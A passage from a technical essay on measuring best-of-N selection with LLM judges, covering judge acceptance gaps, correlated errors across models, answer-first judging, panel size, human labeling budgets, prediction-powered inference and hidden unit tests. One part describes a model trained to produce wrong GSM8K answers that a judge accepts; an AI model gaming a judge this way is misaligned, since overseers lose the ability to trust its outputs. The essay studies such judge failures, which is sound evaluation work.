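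Zhou then had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, and some of these models graded under both a strict and a lenient instruction. The table shows the gap at N = 16. A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer winners than passed the tests.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
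| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

Each of these judges scored winners it had picked itself, so the table doesn't show how one judge would score another's picks. It does show that the level of a judge's score means little. Changing the instruction moved Llama's gap by 0.83, even though the programs and test results stayed the same.

Llama would also have been useless as judge B with either a strict or a more balanced prompt. In a related test on single programs, it accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones with the strict prompt, so t − w was 0.10. With the more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones, so t − w was 0.05. B's curve would therefore have at most a tenth of the true curve's height, and readers could easily mistake such a flat curve for evidence that N doesn't matter.

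A smaller experiment used 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 16 solutions each. Ministral-3-8B judged its own solutions, and the gap reached 0.348 at N = 16. This number is less reliable, because 21% of the solutions were cut off and 32% had no readable final answer. Among the 300 solutions that were complete and had a readable final answer, the gap for a single solution was still 0.143.

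### Making the judge answer first

Zhou attributes the wrong acceptances to anchoring, meaning that a judge shown a finished answer leans towards it instead of checking it. In a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-4B judged answers from a model trained to produce answers that Qwen3-4B would accept. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution and reject when in doubt.

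The remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and to count the candidate as correct only if the two match. With this change, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the prompt included the candidate from the start.

This works because a judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it errs on the problems where the candidate answer is wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of all the problems, which would put the limit at about 7%, but the problems where the candidate is wrong are probably harder than average, so the real limit may be higher.

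A judge that can't solve the problem gets no protection from this. On the coding problems, answering first made the 1.7B judge worse:

| Judge | Gap at N = 16, judging directly | Gap at N = 16, answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. For the 8B judge, the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.064 to 0.237, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The results were similar when the judge had to write a complete program instead of a sketch.

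The 8B judge's gap fell to zero for a single program but was still 0.227 at N = 16, probably because the limit on false acceptance applies only to an answer that the judge did not choose. A judge that searches 16 programs for one it accepts has up to 16 chances to accept a wrong one, which is the winner's curse again. This is a good reason to use an answer-first judge as B, where it only scores winners that A picked.

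The method needs answers that can be compared for a match, so it doesn't yet extend to essays or advice. It is also weaker when there are few possible wrong answers, because wrong answers then match by chance more often.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions with up to ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

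Some of this agreement must come from the questions themselves, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The cause hardly matters for choosing N, because a wrong answer that both A and B favor inflates B's curve either way.

Suppose that when a candidate answer is wrong, an answer-first judge also gets the question wrong 30% of the time, and in 60% of those cases it picks the same wrong option. It then accepts 18% of the wrong answers. The same judge would accept far fewer on GSM8K, where a wrong answer can be almost any number.

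Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, and some did so most for models from their own company. They understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. B's curve may therefore also mislead if selection raises the winners' accuracy above B's own, by showing a plateau or a fall that isn't there.

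Using a better judge from another company may help less than expected. Evidence suggests that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as the truth. Across 1,000 items, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.56. Pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but would have been wrong together on fewer than one if their errors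 were independent.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46, so a prompt that makes a judge think longer doesn't necessarily make it more independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) covers the most recent models in these studies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much smaller open-weight models.

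Part of that 0.56 could come from mistakes in the labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges were right on those items, all the judges would be marked wrong on the same items. For two judges with 8% measured error and otherwise independent mistakes, the bad labels alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges make many more errors of their own, so the test is weak evidence about very accurate judges.

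Their most useful finding for choosing B is that the errors of large commercial models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. If A is a strong commercial model, a weaker open-weight model may therefore be the better second judge. The drawback is that a less accurate judge flattens the measured curve. If a judge scores both correct and incorrect answers accurately 66% of the time, the measured curve has 32% of the true curve's height, compared with 84% for a judge that is accurate 92% of the time. Detecting the same change in quality takes roughly seven times as many prompts with the weaker judge. This can be worthwhile, since more prompts reduce noise but can't remove an error that both judges share.

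### What an "effective number of judges" means

Another common idea is to use a panel of judges as B. Researchers describe a panel's value by its effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is

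v·(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting these equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
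| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

The ceiling comes from error that all the judges share. Each judge's error can be split into this shared part, with variance ρv, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)v. Averaging k judges divides the variance of the separate parts by k, but it leaves the shared part unchanged because that part is the same in every judge's score.

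The errors a judge shares with A do the most damage to the choice of N, because its separate errors mostly average out over prompts. For example, if a panel's three judges share 100%, 80% and 20% of the invented judge's flaw, their average score contains 67% of the flaw and puts the best N at 25. The judge that shares 20% would put it at 13 on its own, much closer to the true best N of 11.

The effective number doesn't capture this, because it measures how the panel's members correlate with one another, not with A. A flaw in the top 1% or 2% of A's ranking would also barely change correlations measured on ordinary answers. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed labels on pairs where judges strongly biased towards one answer position had backed the worse answer. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective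 number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

A large effective number doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The panel of eleven had the highest effective number in the table, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three commercial models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. In Kohli's data, the best single judge matched or beat the panel of nine on all three sentence tasks.

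Requiring unanimity is stricter than averaging, but it has the same weakness. In Zhou's coding data, all three judges in a panel accepted 16.4% of wrong programs. The strictest of the three accepted 25.7% on its own, so adding the other two removed only about a third of its false acceptances.

### A rising curve under a separate grader

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the gains under a separate grader rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40. This continued rise is the hoped-for pattern, but its value as evidence depends on how independent the grader was.

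Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 200 science and 200 medical questions. The selection judge was either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the grader was always GPT-OSS-120B. The winners beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge, subject and N.

Several features of the design help make the grader independent. It is much larger than GPT-OSS-20B and was not used in the selection. It also scored each item on a rubric from 0 to 10 and combined the results, while the selection judges gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100.

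However, the selection judges and the grader used the same rubric for each question. If a medical rubric leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, neither is likely to penalize an answer that misses it. If the rubric gives points for mentioning six facts, both will give a higher score to an answer that mentions all six, whether or not a patient could follow it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that increasing N yields answers that satisfy the rubric better, but weaker evidence that doctors or scientists would prefer those answers.

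The selection judges also had the advantage of a rubric, which most deployed systems lack because few users supply one with their question. A judge without a rubric might gain less from N = 40, or peak at a smaller N.

GPT-OSS-20B and the grader belong to the same model family, so the grader might have favored that judge's picks. Other results in the study suggest that any such effect was small. When the two judges guided revisions of an answer or a step-by-step search for one, the same grader scored the Qwen-guided outputs higher in every matched comparison. Qwen may simply be the better judge, so this doesn't rule out favoritism, but any favoritism wasn't strong enough to decide the results.

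The shared rubric seems the more serious problem. One way to test its effect would be to split each rubric at random, show half the items to the selection judge, and grade on the other half. If the gain at N = 40 persisted, it would be much harder to attribute to shared omissions.

For now, the study supports using N = 40 over N = 4 when the rubric describes what the user wants. It doesn't show that quality keeps rising beyond 40, or that it rises up to 40 without a rubric. In the invented example above, B's scores also rose until N = 39 when B shared 80% of A's flaw.

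### Testing a second judge for independence

A modest number of trusted labels, from people or an answer key, is enough to check whether B shares A's errors. The check uses only wrong answers, because two good judges should agree on right answers.

Suppose judges A and B each accept 60 of 200 labeled wrong answers. A counts as accepting an answer if it ranks the answer near the top of its candidate pool, since winners at large N come from there. If the judges err independently, they should have about 200 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18 accepted answers in common, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 24 or more would be a warning that their errors are correlated.

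Suppose the actual count is 30. B then accepts half of the wrong answers that A accepts and only 21% of the others. The share of wrong winners that B accepts therefore rises from 30% at N = 1 to 50% at large N. If half of all winners are wrong at every N, B's curve rises by 10 points while true quality stays flat.

The comparison should group answers by prompt. Some prompts have wrong answers so convincing that both judges accept most of them, and pooling these prompts with easy ones makes the judges look more dependent than they are. If each judge accepts 8 of 10 wrong answers to one prompt and 2 of 10 to another, pooling all 20 answers predicts 5 joint acceptances, while working prompt by prompt predicts 6.4 + 0.4 = 6.8. If the actual count is 7, the pooled calculation finds an excess of 40%, but within prompts there is almost none. Shuffling B's verdicts among the wrong answers to each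 prompt many times shows how often chance alone produces at least as many joint acceptances.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows why the baseline needs this care. The study tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts Jev was most confident in from each of seven data sets. Three language-model judges repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

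That number alone would exaggerate the problem, because judges that all tend to grade low will often give the same wrong grade. So the researchers also measured how often each language model gave that wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and the same correct label. Those rates predicted 50.3%, and the actual number was still far higher. The excess appeared in the verdicts that matter most for best-of-N, because a wrong answer wins when the judge makes a confident mistake in its favor. However, 62 of the 72 confident errors on data sets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable opinions.

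The ratio of actual to predicted joint acceptance can understate how much judges depend on each other, because joint acceptance can't exceed the strictest judge's acceptance rate. In Zhou's coding data, three judges jointly accepted wrong programs 2.38 times as often as independence predicts. On GSM8K, after training against a judge, the ratio was only 1.17, with 581 joint acceptances against about 497 predicted. But the strictest GSM8K judge's rate was 57%, and independence already predicted 47% joint acceptance, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded about 1.2. The GSM8K judges showed 83% of the largest possible excess, compared with about half for the coding judges, so they weren't more independent despite their lower ratio.

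It is clearer to tabulate B's acceptance rate for wrong answers at several levels of A's ranking. If the rate is flat, B's curve should peak close to the right N. If the rate rises towards the top of the ranking, B's curve is too optimistic at large N, and the size of the rise shows by how much. The same table for right answers shows whether t also stays constant.

A random sample contains very few answers from the top of A's ranking, so it is better to label answers that A selects at large N, along with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Calling B repeatedly on the same answer doesn't add to the sample, because the repeated calls mostly reproduce B's systematic errors.

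## Scoring the winners with human labels

Human raters can replace the second judge. They are less likely than another model to share the selection judge's errors, but their time is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. A team that can afford only a few hundred or a few thousand labels therefore has to decide what to measure and which answers to label.

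### Agreement within a prompt

A common way to check a judge is to correlate its scores with human labels on a sample of answers. A high correlation may mostly reflect differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt (see the first section).

In Landesberg's best-of-4 test on 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. This is how the overall correlation between scores and labels could be 0.47 when the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between scores and labels after each prompt's average is subtracted from both.

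Recovery measures the benefit of selection more directly:

recovery = (winner's average − random answer's average) / (best answer's average − random answer's average).

If the judge gives the same score to four answers with true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the system picks one at random and recovery is zero, however well the judge distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones. Landesberg's judge gave tied scores in about 67% of within-prompt comparisons. Its recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

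In the normal model from the first section, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. A perfect judge gains sκ, and a noisy one gains (s²/σ²)·σκ, which is s/σ times as much, and s/σ is the correlation between proxy and true scores. Real judges have ties and other irregularities, but five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 prompts came fairly close to this prediction:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
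|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Under the normal model, recovery is also the same at every N. Good recovery at N = 4 is therefore a reason to use the judge, but we can't use it to choose between N = 4 and N = 64. To make that choice, we need labels for the winners at each N.

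The labeled answers should also come from the system that will use the judge. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at comparing ordinary answers.

The judging format also matters. Pairwise judging raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% in best-of-2, on 7,000 pairs that included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer. But with four answers, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. A gain in best-of-2 is therefore weak evidence about larger N.

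### Who made the reference labels?

Landesberg took the reference labels for the 5,000 prompts from an earlier data release and doesn't say who or what produced them. A remark in an appendix implies that they were human, but *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses GPT-5 scores as the labels for what seems to be the same data, with Chatbot Arena prompts and a matching set of five answering systems. The labels in Landesberg's main test therefore probably came from a model. Two of the appendix tests explicitly use GPT-5.2 as the reference.

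It is also unclear which model was the judge in the main test. Landesberg names GPT-5, in the same version that seems to have produced the labels. But it would be strange for GPT-5 to have a correlation of only 0.47 with its own earlier scores, and for its recovery to be 21.0% in the main test but 79.8% in the 40-prompt test. The main test may instead have used scores from GPT-4.1-nano, the cheap judge in the 2025 study. Either way, the 21.0% is not a reliable measure of GPT-5's ability as a judge. GPT-5.2's high recovery may also partly reflect its similarity to the model that made the labels.

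The difference between overall and within-prompt agreement also appeared with an answer key, so it does not depend on these labels. On 512 math problems with 32 answers each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Other studies also use labels that come partly from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. This can be a reasonable way to save effort, but a judge's agreement with these labels is partly agreement between models. Anyone who uses a published result to choose a judge should check who made the labels.

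### Pairs are easier than sets

Many tests of judges use pairs of answers, while best-of-N requires the judge to pick from a larger set. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, compared the two tasks for judges of research agents, which search for information and write reports. They copied records of agents' work and used a language model to plant one specific error in each copy. Two human annotators checked that the error was present in the copy and absent from the original. The label therefore comes from the planted error, and nobody has to rate overall quality.

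When judges scored the records one at a time, even the best judge scored the original above the flawed copy in only 45.7% of cases for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Ties counted as failures, which probably helps explain why two models scored 0% on reasoning errors.

Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set with four to seven flawed copies, and the drop was largest for errors in the agent's working process. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to outscore every copy. If each of five comparisons succeeded independently with probability 0.55, all five would succeed only 5% of the time. The true figure should be higher because the comparisons all involve the same original and so are not independent.

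These sets are also unusually hard because each copy differs from the original in only one place. Ordinary candidates differ more, and several are often good. The result is a good reason not to estimate best-of-N performance from pairs, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a typical system would lose.

### Labeling only the winners

To measure the quality curve, people only need to label answers that win at some N. In the Berlin Wall example from the first section, the model wrote answer A first, so A wins at N = 1 with a score of 6.1. Answer B came second and scored 7.4. It wins at N = 2, 3 and 4 because C and D both scored lower, so two labels cover all four values of N.

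In general, the answer in position i becomes the new winner only if it beats all the answers before it. The order is random, so the highest-scoring of the first i answers is equally likely to be in any position, and the chance that it is the newest is 1/i. The expected number of distinct winners among M answers is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.

This sum grows very slowly:

| M | Distinct winners per prompt | Labels for 200 prompts |
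|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | 417 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 676 |
| 64 | 4.7 | 949 |
| 256 | 6.1 | 1,225 |

Covering every N up to 64 on 200 prompts takes about 950 labels, though the actual number will vary by chance, usually between 900 and 1,000. If two answers tie, the system's own tie-breaking rule should decide the winner. A system that keeps the earlier answer changes winners less often, so it needs fewer labels.

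Testing only N = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 takes an average of four labels per prompt, only slightly fewer than the 4.7 needed to test every value from 1 to 64, because each doubling of N produces a new winner half the time. Comparing just N = 16 and N = 64 takes an average of 1.5 labels per prompt. The winner is the same at both values on a quarter of prompts, which need no labels because the difference is zero. The other prompts need two labels each.

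### When to label the whole pool

Labeling all 64 answers to 200 prompts takes 12,800 labels, more than 13 times as many as labeling only the winners in one order. With the full set of labels, the all-subsets formula that OpenAI describes can average over every possible order of the answers instead of relying on one.

Labeling the whole pool instead of only the winners has a limited benefit. At N = 64 it has none, because the only subset of that size is the whole pool, so both methods use the same winner. For the change from N = 16 to N = 64, it reduces the variance from the choice of answers by a factor of about 2.3, assuming label variance is the same at every rank. Labeling only the winners gives the same reduction if the number of prompts rises from 200 to 460, which takes about 2,200 labels. The extra prompts also reduce the variance from differences between prompts.

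A compromise is to label the judge's ten highest-ranked answers to each prompt. These answers carry about 96% of the weight in the all-subsets formula at N = 16, and more at larger N. For N between 16 and 64, this gives most of the benefit of labeling the whole pool and takes 2,000 labels for 200 prompts.

The main advantage of labeling the whole pool is that the team can reuse the labels. A new selection judge will pick different winners, and if people labeled only the old winners, many of the new ones will have no label. With a fully labeled pool, the team can compute a new quality curve immediately. This could be worth the extra effort for a team comparing several judges, especially if the raters will be hard to hire again. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by experts, lists losing access to those experts as an obstacle to testing newer models.

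### How many prompts to label

A pilot with 200 prompts can cover every N but can't detect small differences in correctness between them. Suppose people label each winner right or wrong, and the winners at N = 16 and N = 64 get different labels on 30% of prompts. If the N = 64 winner is right 5 percentage points more often, then it must be the only right one on 17.5% of prompts, and the N = 16 winner the only right one on 12.5%. The difference for one prompt is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.30 − 0.05² = 0.2975.

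With 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2975/200), or 3.9 points, so the 5-point difference is well within the noise. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the number of prompts must be

4 × 0.2975 / 0.05² = 476,

or roughly 480. The required number depends strongly on the size of the difference and on how often the winners differ in correctness:

| Winners differ in correctness on | Prompts for a 5-point difference | Prompts for a 2-point difference |
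|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts | 156 | 996 |
| 30% of prompts | 476 | 2,996 |

These numbers are optimistic, because when the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference falls below that threshold half the time. In the 5-point example, an 80% chance of reaching that threshold requires about 960 prompts, or about 1,440 labels at 1.5 per prompt. Small differences between neighboring values of N may therefore require too many labels to measure, and a team might reasonably choose the smaller N when it can't tell which is better. The confidence interval should always come from resampling whole prompts, as in the section on fixed pools.

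A right-or-wrong label may be too coarse for essays or advice, so raters can instead compare two winners side by side. Comparing every pair of winners up to N = 64 takes about 10 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each winner only with the one it replaced takes 3.7. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the same trade-off for model judges, where the number of pairs grows quadratically but scoring answers separately can miss subtle differences.

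Random choice is a sensible way to pick the prompts. In simulations of estimating recovery, Landesberg tried favoring prompts where the judge appears uncertain because its top two scores are close. These score gaps were a poor guide to where the judge's choices mattered. The variance was 20% higher than with random choice when labeling a quarter of the prompts, and twice as high when labeling half.

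More elaborate methods can do better than random choice for some purposes. Unell and colleagues estimated how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Their method draws 20 random subsets of answers and compares the judge's agreement with other language models on each subset to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label only the subset where the two are closest. Across 15 data sets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random choice for the same accuracy. But a subset that represents the judge's correlation with people well may not represent the winners' quality well.

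### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

Human labels can also correct the second judge, B, instead of replacing it. The most common method is prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the average of many cheap predictions using a small sample for which the truth is known. Applied to best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. B scores the best-of-N winners on a large set of prompts.
2. People label the winners on a separate, randomly chosen set of prompts, and B scores those winners too.
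3. The average amount by which B's scores exceed the human labels is subtracted from B's average on the large set.

In symbols, for each N,

corrected quality = average of B on unlabeled prompts − average of (B − H) on labeled prompts,

where H is the human label. Here is an invented example with 4,800 unlabeled and 200 labeled prompts:

| N | B, unlabeled prompts | B, labeled prompts | People, labeled prompts | Corrected quality |
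|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 71% | 63% | 62% |
| 64 | 76% | 78% | 62% | 60% |

From N = 16 to N = 64, B's scores rise by 6 points, but the amount by which B overrates the winners grows from 8 points to 16. The corrected scores fall by 2 points. With only 200 labeled prompts, a change this small could easily be noise, but the 6-point rise in B's scores is clearly not reliable evidence that the winners improved.

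The correction removes B's average error whatever its cause, even if B shares many of A's mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction is unbiased as long as the labeled items are a random sample of the population being scored. To choose N, people must therefore label a random sample of winners at every N under consideration. Labels for ordinary answers only reveal B's error at N = 1, which may be much smaller than at N = 64.

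Landesberg and Narayan used labeled answers from one system to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into GPT-5's scores, then applied the conversion to other systems. It worked for three of them, but it overestimated the quality of one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking each new system with 50 to 200 labels. Best-of-64 should count as a new system because its winners differ from the model's ordinary answers. Such a check would catch an error of 0.31, but even 200 right-or-wrong labels could leave a standard error of more than 3 percentage points, which is too large for comparing neighboring values of N.

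### When the correction saves little

The corrected estimate is unbiased but can still be noisy. With plenty of unlabeled prompts, its variance is approximately the variance of B − H divided by the number of labeled prompts. The variance of an estimate from the human labels alone is the variance of H divided by the same number. If B agrees poorly with the human labels, B − H varies more than H does, and the correction makes the estimate noisier.

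A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving B a weight λ:

human average + λ × (B's average on unlabeled prompts − B's average on labeled prompts).

At λ = 0, this is the human average alone, and at λ = 1 it is the basic correction. With the best λ, the variance is

1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)

times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between B's scores and the labels, n is the number of unlabeled prompts and m is the number of labeled ones. This follows from Chen and colleagues' variance formula. If B's scores and the labels vary equally and unlabeled prompts are unlimited, the results are:

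| Correlation ρ | Variance, basic correction | Variance, tuned correction | With tuning, 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 146% | 93% | 216 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 267 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% | 392 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 1,053 |

The variances are percentages of the variance with human labels alone.

The right ρ depends on the goal. For estimating quality at a single N, it is the correlation between B's score and the human label across prompts, which can be higher because prompts differ in difficulty. For comparing two values of N, it is the correlation between the change in B's score and the change in the human label on the same prompt. Prompt difficulty cancels out of these changes, so the within-prompt correlation is a better guide. Landesberg's main test found correlations of 0.47 across prompts and 0.27 within prompts. With these values, the correction would reduce the variance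 by 22% for estimating quality but only 7% for choosing N. The reduction for choosing N could be even smaller in practice, because the winners at two large values of N are often similar in quality.

Prediction-powered inference is therefore more useful for reporting a system's quality than for choosing its N, unless B is very good at comparing answers to the same prompt. A judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number of labels needed. Researchers can estimate ρ from the labeled pilot before paying to judge thousands of unlabeled prompts.

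### Other corrections and recent uses

An older correction uses the rates at which B accepts right answers, t, and wrong answers, w. If B accepts a share p of the winners, the estimated share of winners that are right is (p − w)/(t − w). When t and w are close, small errors in any of the three rates become large errors in the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method has larger variance than prediction-powered inference. In Landesberg and Narayan's test on 9,999 preference pairs, the older correction's typical error was 0.061, compared with 0.004 for their method, which uses the judge's full range of scores.

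The older method's one advantage is that it still works when the share of right answers in the labeled sample is unrepresentative. Landesberg and Narayan lowered this share from about 51% to 30%, which biased their own method by 14 points but left the older one almost unaffected. In principle, a team could therefore label ordinary answers once and use the same t and w at every N. But this requires t and w to stay constant as N grows, and w in particular may rise, for the reasons given in the previous section.

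*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses these corrections to evaluate search results, where people label single documents but quality is measured for a whole query. It tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge, if accurate enough, can give a less noisy estimate than human labels alone. Both studies estimate the quality of a fixed system, so the savings in human labels may not carry over to comparisons between values of N.

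### When people are wrong

Human labels are also a proxy. OpenAI notes that human preferences can fail to capture what we care about. Raters also often disagree, as the human annotators in AlpacaFarm did. *EuroExec* says that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated evaluation, lists disagreement between annotators as a limit on reproducibility.

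Random mistakes mostly make the quality curve flatter and noisier. Suppose each rater gives the wrong label 15% of the time, regardless of the correct label. In the earlier comparison of N = 16 and N = 64, the 5-point difference would shrink to 3.5 points, and reaching two standard errors would take about 1,100 prompts instead of 480. Having three people label each winner and taking the majority would reduce this to about 650 prompts but raise the total number of ratings from 1,650 to about 2,900. If mistakes are random and prompts are plentiful, labeling more prompts once is more efficient than labeling the same ones repeatedly. Having a second rater label a small share of the prompts is still worthwhile, because it shows how much raters disagree.

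Some raters are also stricter than others. If one person grades all the winners for a prompt, that person's strictness mostly cancels out when comparing different N. The rater should see the answers in random order, without the judge's scores or the values of N, since knowing that an answer won at N = 64 could influence the grade.

Rater errors are more serious when they grow with N. A selection judge that rewards confidence and polish will pick more confident and polished answers as N increases, and these qualities can mislead people too. Suppose raters accept 95% of right answers at every N, but accept 10% of wrong winners at N = 1 and 25% at N = 64. If the true success rate falls from 60% to 58% over that range, the raters' acceptance rate rises from 61% to about 66%. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce this false rise, because it corrects B towards the human labels, whether or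 not they are right.

The size of this effect for best-of-N winners is uncertain and probably depends on the task and how carefully raters check. A rater who spends two minutes on a medical answer may judge mostly by its tone, while a doctor who looks up each claim is much harder to mislead. One remedy is to have experts carefully check a random subset of the labeled winners at each N. The team can then treat the ordinary raters as the cheap judge and use prediction-powered inference to correct their labels towards the experts'.

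Teams can also test their raters with planted errors, as Wang and colleagues did with language-model judges. A team member takes an expert-verified answer, adds one serious mistake without changing the style, and mixes it in with the real winners. The share of these answers that raters accept is an estimate of how often they miss such mistakes. The planted errors should resemble those in the selection judge's top-ranked wrong answers, because a rater who catches an obvious arithmetic slip may still accept an invented citation.

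## Scoring the winners with tests and exact answers

For some tasks, a verifier such as a set of unit tests or an answer key can grade the winners. Confident wording doesn't affect these checks. Grading takes little effort, so a team can grade the whole candidate pool and apply the all-subsets formula to it. But verifiers make mistakes, and a verifier used to pick the winners can't grade them fairly.

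### Selecting tests and hidden tests

A coding system can use unit tests to select a program or to score it. Selection tests run on all N programs, and the system returns one that passes. Hidden tests are used only for scoring, so their results never affect which program the system returns. A test that helps select the winner is part of the selection judge and is no longer held out. A program that passed because of a gap in the selection tests will pass them again when the team reruns them.

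The usual solution is to select with a benchmark's ordinary tests and score with a longer, hidden set. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, did this with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests to the same exercises. From each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

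One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. A team that used the original tests both to select and to score programs would have missed all of these errors.

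Without an extended test set, a team can select with half of its tests and score with the other half. But if the programmer who wrote the tests forgot about empty lists, both halves will probably omit them, much as a shared rubric can omit the same fact for both judges. Hidden tests written by a different author are safer.

Exact answers are useful mainly for scoring winners on a sample of questions with known answers, because anyone who already has the answer to a user's question doesn't need to select among a model's attempts.

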